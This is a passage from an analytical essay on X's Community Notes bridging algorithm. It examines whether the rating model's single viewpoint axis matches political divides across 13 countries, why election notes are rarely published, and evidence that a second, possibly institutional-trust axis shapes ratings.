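The drawback is that either side could block an accurate note. This already happens under the present rule, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). After the June primary, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. An automated results feed had added one group of candidates' votes a minute before the other group's, and Pratt had received 21,870 across the two updates. More than 50 notes corrected the claim,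 but none was published, and a lack of ratings was not the reason. They would still have gone unpublished under a rule that sets a high bar on each side.

Another option is to have experts judge some of the notes and choose a zero that agrees with the experts. If an expert says A is better than B in the three-rater example, zero can't be above 0.1, but it could still be far to the left. A zero at −1 would give A a quality of 1.8 and B −0.4, which also agrees with the expert. X would need a range of judgments, including some where the better note leans right and some where it leans left. Even then, the zero would reflect the experts' perspective, and users would have to accept X's choice of experts.

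X could also use evidence about the notes themselves, such as whether they cite sources. This evidence bears directly on quality and doesn't depend on where the axis's zero is placed. But nearly every note already includes a link, so X would have to judge how good the source is. People who distrust official statistics or mainstream news would dispute many of those judgments.

X has added a check that compares a note's raters with a random sample of raters. A Community Notes post announced it as protection against manipulation. It targets notes that are about to be published but score significantly lower with the randomly sampled raters. The check could expose a group that organized to rate a particular note, since its members would be unlikely to dominate the sample.

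The check is less useful for finding the neutral point. If X scores the sample using the rater positions it has already fitted, a misplaced zero affects both scores in the same way. With zero at 1 in the three-rater example, any two of the three raters give note A the same quality of −0.2. If X averages the sample's ratings directly, the result reflects the average person in the sampled group, who may not be neutral either. The check also covers only notes that are about to be published. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a hostile minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep a helpful note from being published, and a test for undeserved approval would not catch that.

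## What the axis matches in the United States and twelve other countries

To find out what the axis represents, researchers have to compare it with information from outside Community Notes. In a 2026 *Science Advances* study, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made the broadest comparison so far. They used the 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings submitted before March 2025 to test whether the axis follows the main political divide in each of 13 countries.

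### Estimating politics from who follows whom

X keeps raters anonymous, so the researchers couldn't look up a rater's politics. Instead, they looked at the politics of the people whose posts the notes try to correct. If the axis is political, notes on left-wing users' posts should mostly have factors on one side of zero and notes on right-wing users' posts on the other, because each camp likes notes that correct its opponents.

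To place the authors politically, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the followers of national legislators on X. They kept accounts that followed at least three legislators and had at least 25 followers of their own. They then assumed that people prefer to follow politicians close to their own views:

log-odds that account i follows legislator j = α_i + β_j − γ × (distance between i and j)²

Here α_i is the account's general tendency to follow legislators, β_j is the legislator's popularity, and γ sets how much distance matters. Fitting this model gives every account and legislator a position in a political space with several dimensions. The first dimension, which explains more of who follows whom than any other, is the study's measure of a country's main political divide.

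These dimensions also have no labels. To interpret them, the researchers used two scales from the Global Party Survey. Norris's *Measuring Populism Worldwide* describes the survey as drawing on 1,861 experts and covering 1,043 parties in 163 countries. One scale places parties from left to right. The other, which the study calls Anti-Elite, measures populist rhetoric, including hostility to elites and institutions. The researchers averaged the positions of each party's legislators, found the conversion that best turned these averages into the experts' scores, and applied it to every account.

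Thirteen countries had at least 1,000 accounts with both an estimated position and a note on one of their posts. For these countries, the researchers fit the one-axis model themselves, without X's additional rounds and filters, and compared the resulting note factors with the accounts' positions.

### The match in the United States

In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress have a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members have a positive one. Left-leaning raters are therefore at the negative end and right-leaning raters at the positive end.

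The match is weaker for people who aren't politicians. Among notes on posts by accounts that follow at least ten members of Congress, 82.2% have a positive factor when the account follows mostly Democrats, and 85.1% have a negative factor when it follows mostly Republicans.

The study's main measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a political scale puts two random accounts in the expected order, when one account's notes mostly have a positive factor and the other's mostly have a negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The US Left-Right scale scores 0.822.

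Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked the axis without follower data, using 109 US news outlets that Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates political bias in the news, had placed on a left-right scale. They compared each outlet's rating with the average axis position of the contributors who cited it in their notes. The correlation was 0.744, so contributors toward the right of the axis tend to cite outlets that Ad Fontes places toward the right.

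The researchers also used the axis to examine an apparent imbalance between the parties. Of the US posts with proposed notes that were still online, 8.3% of those by left-leaning accounts had a published note, compared with 12.9% of those by right-leaning accounts. But authors often delete a post after a note appears on it. Using the note factor as a proxy for the politics of authors whose posts were gone, the researchers estimated that left-leaning authors deleted 45.2% of such posts and right-leaning authors 35.9%. Adjusting for this raises the shares to 11.8% and 15.6%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that public data isn't enough to determine how much of the gap is real.

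They found no significant difference between the publication rates of notes with positive and negative factors. This is weak evidence that the neutral point is about right, since a badly misplaced one would tend to favor notes from one end of the axis. But a difference in quality between the two sides' notes could hide that effect.

### The other twelve countries

Across all 13 countries, the main political divide predicts the sign of the note factors with an average AUC of 0.808. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give a range from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland, though their country-by-country results put Argentina higher still, at 0.863. Those results also show how well the two survey scales do, separately and together:

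| Country | Main political divide | Left-Right | Anti-Elite | Both scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Poland | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Spain | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| Germany | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.852 |
| Canada | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.767 |
| Australia | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.824 |
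| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Mexico | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| United Kingdom | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.793 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.816 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 | 0.718 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because outside the United States most of these figures varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 depending on which accounts the researchers held back for testing.

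In Argentina, the axis has much more to do with attitudes to elites than with left and right, while the reverse is true in France. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti highlight Japan and Brazil as countries where the axis reflects Anti-Elite attitudes as well as Left-Right ones. They plotted accounts by their Left-Right and Anti-Elite positions, then found the direction that best separated accounts with mostly positive notes from those with mostly negative ones. In both countries, this direction runs diagonally across the plot.

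In Brazil, the Anti-Elite scale alone scores 0.552, hardly better than guessing, yet adding it to the Left-Right scale raises the score from 0.726 to 0.767. This can happen when two influences cancel out. Suppose hostility to elites pushes Brazilian accounts toward one end of the axis, but people hostile to elites also tend to hold left-right views that push them toward the other end. The Anti-Elite scale would then predict almost nothing alone, but it would still help distinguish between accounts with the same left-right position.

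Even together, the two scales do worse in Brazil than the main political divide, which scores 0.831. Both scales seem to miss something that divides Brazilian politicians' followers and also shows up in the ratings. The evidence of a tilt is weaker for Japan, because adding the Anti-Elite scale doesn't improve the prediction.

The United States scores exactly 0.822 in every column, probably because of how the conversion works. Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to France in *Mapping the political landscape from data traces* and limit the conversion to one dimension fewer than the number of parties. With two parties, only one dimension remains, so the US Left-Right and Anti-Elite scales would be the same line with different numbers on it. If so, the US result shows that the axis follows the divide between Democrats and Republicans, but it can't show how much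 of that divide concerns left-right policy and how much trust in institutions.

"Left" and "right" also mean different things in different countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked their Left-Right scale against users' profile descriptions. In Poland, the scale separated self-described left-wingers from right-wingers but put them in reverse order. The survey's Left-Right scale is mostly about economics, and Poland's Law and Justice party combines conservative social views with some left-leaning economic policies. The reversal doesn't affect the AUCs, since either end of the axis can be treated as positive.

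Poland isn't the only such case. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) compares people's views on issues with where they place themselves from left to right. On social issues, the correlation is 0.51 in the United States and 0.50 in France, but −0.20 in Slovakia and −0.18 in Czechia. On economic issues, it is 0.47 in the United States and about zero in Taiwan, Indonesia, Nigeria and Tunisia. So an axis could match "Left-Right" in two countries but separate people over different issues in each.

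### Why election notes fare badly

If the axis follows a country's main political divide, notes about elections should be especially hard to get published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this for the 2024 elections in the United States, the United Kingdom and France and the 2025 election in Germany. In all four countries, election notes were less likely to be published than other notes. In the United States, as noted earlier, the rates were 6.9% for election notes and 14.7% for other notes.

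The researchers identified election notes by keywords, and repeated the count 250 times with a random half of the keywords to check that the result didn't depend on a few words. The keyword lists are broad, with "president" and "Georgia" in the American one and "economy", "immigration" and "NHS" in the British one. The comparison is therefore closer to one of political notes with all notes than to a study of claims about candidates and voting.

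Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the shortfall to the system's design, which holds back notes that split raters along the axis, whether or not they are accurate. An election produces many such notes because it brings out the disagreement that the axis represents. How many of them go unpublished also depends on where X sets the publication threshold and how heavily it penalizes intercepts compared with factors.

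The researchers found the same pattern when they compared individual accounts. Of the posts by Kamala Harris's campaign account that attracted proposed notes and were still online, 0.1% had a published note. The figure was 2.6% for Elon Musk's account and 33.1% for one prominent conspiracy account, so left and right can apparently agree about the conspiracy account fairly often.

Low publication rates could also mean that people write worse notes about politics, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't assess whether the election notes were accurate. The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods. The falsehoods are winning* (2024) reports a study that did, by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center examined 283 posts with election claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading and that had at least one proposed note. It judged that 229 of the posts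 had an accurate, relevant note, but X had published one on only 20. Poor notes can't explain why the other 209 had none published, though some of their notes may have had too few ratings. Keith Coleman of X replied that the high bar for publication makes notes effective, and that thousands of notes on elections and politics had met it that year.

Good sources seem to help notes get published, but most US notes that cited professional fact-checks still weren't. Their publication rate was 21.3%, well above average. The rate was 26.9% when the writer was on the right of the axis and 17.6% when the writer was on the left.

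### What the comparison could not detect

The study is good evidence that the axis is political and that it picks up a major divide in most of the 13 countries. It is much weaker evidence that one axis is enough, because the method could detect only certain kinds of disagreement.

Its measure of politics comes entirely from which legislators people follow, and its two labeled scales come from the positions of parties. Such data barely show disagreements that cut across parties. If supporters of every party were equally split over vaccines, religion or a regional dispute, accounts on both sides would follow mostly the same politicians, and the method would put them in the same place.

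The comparison also covers only about a quarter of all notes, roughly 462,000 across the 13 country samples. The excluded notes include those on posts by people who follow fewer than three legislators and those on posts that had disappeared. Authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with a published note but only 15.1% of the others, so the sample overrepresents unpublished notes. These notes are more likely to have split raters along the axis, which may make the axis look more clearly political than it is across all notes.

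Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested only two labeled scales, and they acknowledge that the axis may also reflect issues they didn't consider. A high AUC doesn't rule this out. The measure uses only whether each note's factor is positive or negative, and many different scales can predict that for most notes if the attitudes they measure are correlated.

In France, an axis that matches one political divide well can still miss another. In *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure across social media*, Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti (2026) compared almost a million French X accounts with 1,417 respondents to a nationally representative survey on eight political dimensions. They found two main divides in both groups. The Left-Right divide covers immigration, redistribution, the environment and social liberalism. The second, which they call Global-Local, covers European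 integration, hostility to elites and support for referendums.

The first two components of a standard statistical summary account for more than 90% of the variation in attitudes among the X accounts, but only about half in the survey. The X accounts scored 2.55 on a measure of how many dimensions the attitudes effectively occupy, which runs from 1, where everything lies on one line, to 8, where the eight attitudes are unrelated.

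The X positions come from the same follower method, so parties may make the two divides look neater than they are. The survey doesn't have this problem, because respondents gave their own opinions. The same two groups of issues appear in it, but less strongly.

In France, the Community Notes axis has an AUC of 0.787 for Left-Right and 0.589 for Anti-Elite, which belongs to the Global-Local divide. The axis therefore appears to capture the first of France's two divides and only a little of the second. Neither study tested this directly, and raters may be less divided over Europe and elites than other French users are. Vendeville and colleagues also found that the attitudes of more active users can be described with fewer dimensions, so volunteers who rate dozens of notes may disagree along fewer lines than the public does.

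Andreou and Sirivianos point out that because Community Notes is limited to one dimension, its output can't show that it needed more. They found signs of a second axis when they refitted the ratings without that limit.

### How one axis can fit many countries

A single axis can match party politics in the United States and hostility to elites in Argentina because viewpoint enters the formula's predictions only as the rater factor times the note factor. Only raters and notes linked by ratings therefore have to be on a common scale.

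If nobody rates notes from both country A and country B, reversing the sign of every rater's and note's viewpoint in B doesn't change any predicted rating. For example, if a rater in B is at 0.6 and a note in B is at 0.5, viewpoint adds 0.3 to the predicted rating. After the reversal, the rater is at −0.6 and the note is at −0.5, and viewpoint still adds 0.3. The penalties also stay the same, because they depend on squared values.

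So the ratings can't determine which end of B's line matches which end of A's. The model has in effect fitted two separate lines and stored them in the same set of numbers. The positive end could stand for the political right in A and distrust of official institutions in B, and the single axis would still fit both countries' ratings well.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 59.6% of people who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, though only 7.3% of people who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. They also found that notes on right-leaning accounts' posts tended to have negative factors in every country they studied. If the direction of each country's axis were an independent coin toss, all 13 would agree only about once in 4,096 times. Because the researchers had not forced the directions to agree, they attribute the agreement to people who rated notes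 from more than one country.

But the axis can have the same direction in two countries without meaning the same thing in both. Suppose country A divides over left and right, country B divides over trust in institutions, and ten people rate notes in both. Eight of them side either with the right in A and the distrustful in B, or with the left in A and the trusting in B. The other two have the opposite pairing. The model will fit better with "right" and "distrustful" at the same end. Those ten people settle the direction for everyone, because the other raters' ratings fit equally well either way. The thousands of people who rate only notes from their own country still get their positions from that country's arguments.

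The 13 countries seem to be between these cases. Shared raters connect them closely enough to give the axis a common direction, but its match with the two survey scales varies widely, as Argentina and France show.

### Claims that countries dispute with each other

The following points are inferred from the model and are not findings of the study. Raters at opposite ends of the axis have usually disagreed about some of the same notes if they are in the same country, but not necessarily if they are in different countries. A rater at 0.6 in one country and a rater at −0.6 in another may never have rated the same note, and their positions may come from unrelated arguments. If both mark a note Helpful, the model treats this as agreement between people with opposing views, although they might agree about nearly everything.

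The opposite mistake is possible when whole countries disagree. Suppose countries A and B have a border dispute, and a note about it has 90 raters from A and 10 from B. In each country, half the raters are at +1 and half at −1, for domestic reasons. The note gives A's version. Everyone from A marks it Helpful and everyone from B marks it Not Helpful.

Approval is then 90% at both ends of the axis. Under the simplified rules used earlier, the note has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.40, which is just enough for publication, even though every rater from B rejected it. A note giving B's version gets 10% approval at both ends and an intercept of −0.40, so X rejects it. On this question, bridging works like a vote count, which the larger country wins.

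Real cases would be less clear-cut, because people within a country often disagree about foreign affairs, and X's separate models for some topics and groups of raters could change the result. Opinion on some foreign conflicts may also line up with domestic politics. In the United States, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 5.5% of notes about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict were published, compared with 11.7% of notes about the war between Russia and Ukraine. One possible reason for the gap is that American opinion follows the axis more closely on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

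The issue also matters for Meta, which based its own rating system on X's published algorithm. In September 2026, Meta began testing its version in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has warned that community notes outside the United States could favor dominant political, ethnic or linguistic groups. Raters in the 16 countries can read one another's notes without translation. If Meta fits one axis to all 16 countries, then in a dispute between two of them, the system could favor whichever has more raters.

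## Evidence for a second axis in the ratings

A legislature's voting record has the same form as the table of Community Notes ratings, with a row for each legislator, a column for each vote and a yes or no in most cells. Political scientists have long argued about how many axes it takes to summarize such a table. They usually start with a one-axis model and add axes one at a time until they judge that another would improve the fit too little to justify including it.

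### How many axes a legislature needs

Suppose a vote splits 60 to 40. Someone who guesses that every legislator voted with the majority makes 40 mistakes. If a one-axis model makes only 8, it avoids 80% of those mistakes. By this measure, one axis now explains most voting in the US Senate, and a second axis adds almost nothing. Many researchers have concluded that American politicians disagree along a single left-right line.

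Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested this conclusion on simulated legislatures with 101 members and 525 votes each. Each legislature had two parties, and its members held opinions on one to 20 independent issues. When the parties had the same average opinions, one axis fit the votes as well as it does in the real Senate only if there were very few issues. When the parties differed moderately on a few issues, one axis fit that well even with 15 issues. That difference was about as large as the one between the parties in the Senate of 1959 to 1961, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War.

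Party-line voting obscures the members' other disagreements. A researcher can tell from the fitted axis that the parties are divided, but not whether they are divided over one issue or many.

Aldrich and colleagues suggest fitting the model to each party separately. When they did this for the Senate from 1945 to 2010, they found little sign that its disagreements had become simpler, although the two parties together looked increasingly one-dimensional. They caution that this check could mislead if disagreement within a party is mostly random. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl split up the votes instead of the voters. Votes pooled over a whole Congress often looked one-dimensional, but votes on most major bills and policy areas did not.

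Extra axes can also improve measures of fit through overfitting alone. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, therefore hid 10% of the cells, fitted the model to the rest and checked its predictions of the hidden ones. One axis was enough for the Senate of 2005 to 2007 and for a survey of 2,054 Americans. In the survey, a second axis made the predictions worse. They note that similar models of Netflix film ratings can use 30 or more axes before their predictions get worse, so the method can find many axes where they exist.

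Marble and Tyler also distinguish the number of axes from how much they explain. One axis raised the share of correct predictions by about 20 percentage points in the Senate but only from 62% to 69% in the survey. Most of what it missed in the survey followed no pattern that people shared, so more axes couldn't have predicted it.

These results leave the question open for Community Notes. The survey had only 28 questions, whereas the busiest raters have judged thousands of notes, so ratings could reveal patterns that a survey would miss. Strong polarization between parties can also hide a second axis, but nothing in the simulations suggests that it creates a false one.

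### Predicting hidden ratings with zero to three axes

Andreou and Sirivianos ran the hidden-cells test on Community Notes by hiding a random 2% of the ratings and fitting the model to the rest at ranks 0 to 3, where the rank is the number of axes. They hid individual ratings, so every rater and every note still had other ratings that the model could use to place them. The held-out error is the typical size of the model's mistakes on the hidden ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1.

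| Rank | Held-out error | Improvement from the added axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second axis cuts the error by 6%, an improvement about a quarter as large as the first axis's. The third cuts it by 0.3%. (The researchers calculated the improvements before rounding the errors.) Across five random choices of hidden ratings, the second axis reduced the error by 0.015 to 0.030.

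These figures come from X's July 5, 2026 release, which contained 55.7 million usable ratings. The researchers had fitted their main two-axis model to 212.9 million ratings from the June 14 release, but X keeps only its newest release online, and the July release was about three-quarters smaller. Before the June ratings became unavailable, the researchers had also compared ranks 0 to 2 on them. The second axis reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784, a slightly smaller improvement than in July.

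How the model is trained also affects its error. On the June ratings, the one-axis model's error was 0.2936 when training ended once its predictions of the hidden ratings stopped improving, and 0.3022 when training ran for 300 passes. That difference of 0.0086 is more than half of the second axis's improvement on the same data. Still, the second axis reduced the error on both releases and with every choice of hidden ratings, so a quirk of the training is unlikely to explain the improvement. The third axis's improvement is about a tenth of the 0.0086 difference, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether it is real.

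The study dates from September 2026, so other teams have had little time to repeat it. They can run the rank comparison on whatever ratings X currently publishes, but they can't repeat the main fit with that data.

### Why a large share of the variation proves nothing

In the main two-axis model, 57.4% of the variation in the notes' positions lies along the first axis and 42.6% along the second. Andreou and Sirivianos show that pure noise can produce a second-axis share this large, so the share alone doesn't show that the second axis is important.

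The researchers kept the record of who had rated which note but randomly shuffled the ratings among those pairs. A Helpful rating that one person gave a note about vaccines might become another person's rating of a note about guns. This destroyed any link between raters' viewpoints and their ratings. When the researchers fitted two axes to the shuffled data, the variation still split 50/50 between them, but the model predicted hidden ratings slightly worse than it did with no axes.

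A model with two axes uses both to fit patterns in the ratings, including those that arise by chance. Chance patterns have no preferred direction, so they spread the notes about equally along each axis. The shares show how the model divided what it fitted between the axes, whether or not the patterns were real. With three axes on the July data, the shares were nearly equal, at 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%, even though the third axis hardly improved the predictions.

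The case for a second axis therefore rests on predictions.

### Predicting ratings on unfamiliar topics

An axis could improve predictions without being a viewpoint. It might record which notes are about vaccines, for example, and which raters tend to like notes about vaccines. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by checking whether rater positions learned from some topics predict ratings on others:

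1. They used keywords to sort notes into ten topics. They then set aside the two with the most extreme average positions on the second axis, which were COVID and vaccines, and Ukraine and Russia.
2. They fitted the two-axis model to 45.9 million ratings of notes on the other eight topics. This gave each rater two positions, which they then froze.
3. They took a random half of the ratings of COVID notes and used them to place those notes in relation to the frozen raters.
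4. They predicted the other half of the COVID ratings, then repeated the last two steps for Ukraine.

| Topic left out | Error with no axes | With the first axis | With both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

The second axis reduced the error more than the first on both topics, by 0.064 compared with 0.049 for COVID and by 0.070 compared with 0.031 for Ukraine. So a person's ratings of notes about guns, climate, scams and other subjects help predict how that person will judge a note on vaccines, and much of that information lies outside the first axis.

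The second axis also gives the model an extra number for each note, which might have improved the fit by itself. To check, the researchers shuffled the second-axis positions among the raters and re-estimated the notes' positions. The error was then higher than with one axis, by 0.007 for COVID and 0.006 for Ukraine. The improvement therefore depends on each rater having the right position.

This also shows that the axis measures more than how contested a note is. The model has to predict which raters will like a note, and it couldn't do that just from how much the note divides people.

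The keyword sorting is a weak point. The researchers assigned each note to the first topic whose keywords it matched, checking elections first, and "president" was an election keyword. A note about Ukraine that mentioned a president therefore counted as an election note and stayed in the data used to place the raters. If many notes were like this, the raters' positions were not completely independent of the topics left out.

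### Reading the second axis as trust in institutions

With two axes, each rater and note is a point on a plane. Rotating both axes by the same angle changes the coordinates but none of the predictions, so the ratings don't determine which direction counts as "first". Andreou and Sirivianos set the first axis along the direction in which the notes vary most and the second at right angles to it. This direction is stable in the main fit, where it typically moved by about 0.14 degrees across 400 resamples of the notes.

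To interpret the axes, they compared the average positions of the ten topics:

| Topic | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | +0.077 | −0.195 |
| COVID and vaccines | +0.212 | −0.194 |
| Israel and Gaza | −0.094 | −0.091 |
| Climate | +0.127 | −0.086 |
| AI and technology | +0.030 | −0.056 |
| Elections | −0.002 | −0.047 |
| Scams and fraud | −0.003 | −0.046 |
| Guns | −0.065 | −0.034 |
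| Immigration | +0.039 | −0.025 |
| Cryptocurrency | −0.015 | −0.024 |

Immigration notes average only 0.039 on the first axis because they lie at both ends and nearly cancel out. Their average distance from zero is 0.530, the largest of any topic, so the researchers interpret this axis as left-right politics. All ten topics have negative averages on the second axis, but this may mean little, because a change in raters' leniency can offset an equal shift in every note's position. The distances between topics are more informative.

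On the second axis, COVID and Ukraine are far from the other topics, while immigration is close to cryptocurrency. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that people argue about COVID and Ukraine partly along party lines and partly over whether to believe mainstream institutions and scientific consensus. They therefore call the second axis institutional trust.

They offer two more reasons for the name. First, people tend to write notes that match their own position on the second axis (a correlation of 0.358). Second, X's single axis partly followed attitudes to elites in the 13-country comparison, which could happen if that axis were capturing some of a second disagreement. The first reason is weak. The correlation suggests that a position on the second axis is a lasting trait, but people would also write notes that matched their own side if the trait had nothing to do with trust. Part of the correlation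 may also exist because people write and rate notes on the same subjects.

Research on French Twitter users gives the idea some outside support. *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues, 2024) placed 813 members of parliament and 230,254 of their followers on four scales, based on who followed whom and on expert ratings of the parties. The scales covered left-right politics, nationalism, the European Union and hostility to elites. Two large groups of users both fell between the left and the nationalist right, but one was markedly more hostile to elites. Members of that group mostly followed centrist politicians, so their choice of party would not have revealed their distrust. Attitudes to elites can therefore vary separately from left-right position, at least in France, but the study did not examine Community Notes ratings.

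The spread of notes within each topic fits the name less well. Notes about Israel and Gaza vary slightly more along the second axis than the first, notes about Ukraine vary almost equally along both, and COVID notes vary mainly along the first. If the second axis measured trust in scientific and official bodies, vaccines should split raters along it at least as much as Gaza does. Attitudes to foreign wars or differences between countries could explain the pattern. The topics cover only 21% of notes, and the keywords are mostly English.

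### Other explanations for the second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos did not directly measure raters' trust in institutions, and they present the label as their interpretation. They also checked several other traits that might explain the axis, using raters with at least 50 ratings.

Differences in raters' leniency may account for part of the second axis. The correlation between leniency and second-axis position is −0.23. Distance from the political center may also contribute. If moderates differ from people at both extremes, a single left-right axis can't represent that difference, and the model might use a second axis to do so. The correlation between second-axis position and the square of first-axis position is 0.26. Together, leniency and squared first-axis position explain 9.6% of the variation in raters' second-axis positions.

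Region or language may also explain some of the second axis. X assigns raters to groups by region, country or language, and these groups explain 7.1% of the variation on the second axis, compared with 3.9% on the first. Each of these explanations accounts for a small part of the axis, so the rest could reflect a viewpoint such as trust, but this evidence doesn't show that it does.

Differences in how carefully people rate notes could produce a second axis, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation for this one. Goyal and colleagues argue that some raters pay attention to a note's quality and others hardly do, although they keep a single axis in their own model. X's formula adds the note intercept equally for everyone, so if careful raters respond more strongly to quality, the prediction leaves out the rater's care multiplied by the note's quality. This has the same form as a rater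 factor times a note factor, so a second axis could capture it, and it would carry over to new topics as well. If carefulness were the main explanation, a note's second-axis position should closely follow its intercept, but the correlation is only −0.12 among notes with at least 50 ratings.

A more serious doubt is whether the axis that predicted the COVID and Ukraine ratings is the one Andreou and Sirivianos call institutional trust. The fit without those two topics produced its own pair of axes. Its first axis resembles the main model's first axis (correlation 0.63), but its second is no closer to the main model's second axis (0.26) than to the main model's first (−0.26).

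Some of this mismatch could come from rotation of the axes. In the fit without COVID and Ukraine, raters vary almost equally in both directions, so a small change in the data could rotate the axes a long way. But if rotation were the only difference, the main model's two axes would together reproduce the new axis. Correlations of this size mean that they account for only about 14% of the new axis's variation, assuming the two are uncorrelated among raters. Noise may explain much of the rest, because the smaller fit used about a fifth as many ratings. The researchers conclude that the test shows a second rater trait that carries over between topics, but does not show that the trait is trust.

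A survey of raters' trust in institutions would test the label directly. An easier check would use the links in their notes, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did when they compared the single axis with news outlets' political bias. If the label is right, people toward one end of the second axis should cite health agencies and official statistics more often than people toward the other end who write about the same subjects.

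### Why one axis can still match the main political divide

A second axis could exist even though X's single axis matches the main political divide in most of the countries studied. In the earlier example with 100 raters, the axis matched trait A perfectly, yet trait B decided 40% of the ratings. If A were party preference, comparing the axis with party politics would have shown an excellent match without revealing B's influence.

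The real data show a similar but less extreme pattern. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the June ratings with one axis, a note's distance from zero on that axis depended about four times as strongly on its distance along the first of the two original axes as along the second. The single axis mostly reflects the left-right disagreement and captures only a little of the other one.

The two-axis result also doesn't mean that every country has two major disagreements, because the researchers fitted one model to all countries together. In the earlier example, country A divided over left and right, and country B over trust in institutions. If the people who rate notes in both countries had unrelated views on the two questions, a single position couldn't predict all their ratings. A second axis would then reduce the held-out error even though each country needs only one.

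Running the rank comparison separately for each country's notes would show whether this is happening. Within the United States, researchers could also fit the model separately to left-wing and right-wing raters, as Aldrich and colleagues did with the parties in the Senate. If raters on the same side still divide along a consistent line, party politics and differences between countries can't fully explain the second axis.

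## What happens to notes that divide raters along a missing axis

When raters disagree about something that X's single axis doesn't represent, their ratings still enter the model. The model fits them with the note's intercept, fits them with the note's factor on that axis, or leaves them unexplained. The outcome depends on how many raters are on each side and how closely the dispute follows party lines.

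### One dispute with three kinds of rater pool

Let μ be 0.5, give every rater average leniency, and ignore the penalties. Each rater has a left–right position a, which is +1 for half the raters and −1 for the other half. Each also has a second trait b, again +1 or −1. It could be trust in health agencies or a favorite football player. Everyone with b = +1 marks a certain note Helpful, and everyone else marks it Not Helpful. The model knows a but not b, so its prediction is:

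rating = 0.5 + i_n + a × f_n

As in the earlier two-camp example, i_n is the two political camps' average approval minus 0.5, and f_n is half the difference between their approval levels.

Suppose first that b splits the raters evenly and is unrelated to politics. Half of each political camp likes the note, so its intercept and factor are both 0. The model predicts 0.5, or Somewhat Helpful, for everyone, although nobody gave that rating. A dull note that every rater marked Somewhat Helpful would get the same intercept and factor, so these values don't distinguish a sharply divisive note from a dull one, and neither note gets a verdict.

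Now suppose that 95% of each political camp has b = +1. Approval is 95% on both sides, so the intercept is 0.45 and the factor is 0. X publishes the note even though the other 5% of raters all rejected it. A note giving the minority's side would have an intercept of −0.45, and X would reject it. Publication requires average approval of 90%, so X can publish a note that 10% of raters unanimously reject, provided those raters are spread evenly across left and right.

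Finally, suppose that b splits the raters evenly but has a correlation of 0.5 with a, so that three-quarters of one political camp and one-quarter of the other like the note. The intercept is 0 and the factor is 0.25, so the model treats part of the dispute as left against right. It explains a quarter of the variation in the ratings, and its predictions are worst for raters who disagree with most of their political camp.

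| How b divides the raters | Approval in each political camp | Intercept | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, unrelated to politics | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | No verdict |
| 95% to 5%, unrelated to politics | 95% and 95% | 0.45 | 0 | Published |
| Evenly, correlated with politics | 75% and 25% | 0 | 0.25 | No verdict |

If the model had a second axis for b, with its zero midway between the two sides, the note would have an intercept of 0, a left–right factor of 0 and a factor of 0.5 on b in all three pools. In the evenly split pool, the note would still go unpublished, but its factor on b would show the disagreement. In the pool with 95% approval, the note would lose its high intercept and no longer qualify, even if the zero were somewhat off-center. The average rater in that pool is at 0.9 on b, and moving the zero 40% of the way from the midpoint to that position would raise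 the intercept only to 0.18, still far below the 0.40 threshold.

But a small minority's dispute is unlikely to get an axis, because the model uses an axis where it reduces squared error the most. An axis for b could remove an average squared error of 0.25 per rating on the evenly split note, but only 0.0475 on the note with 95% approval. The lopsided dispute would need about five times as many ratings to influence the axis's direction as much.

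### Publication falls as second-axis division grows

Andreou and Sirivianos measured what happens to real notes that resemble the evenly split one. They took the 20% of notes that divide left from right the least in their two-axis fit and sorted them into five equal groups by distance from zero on the second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. They estimated the notes' positions themselves and used X's own verdicts.

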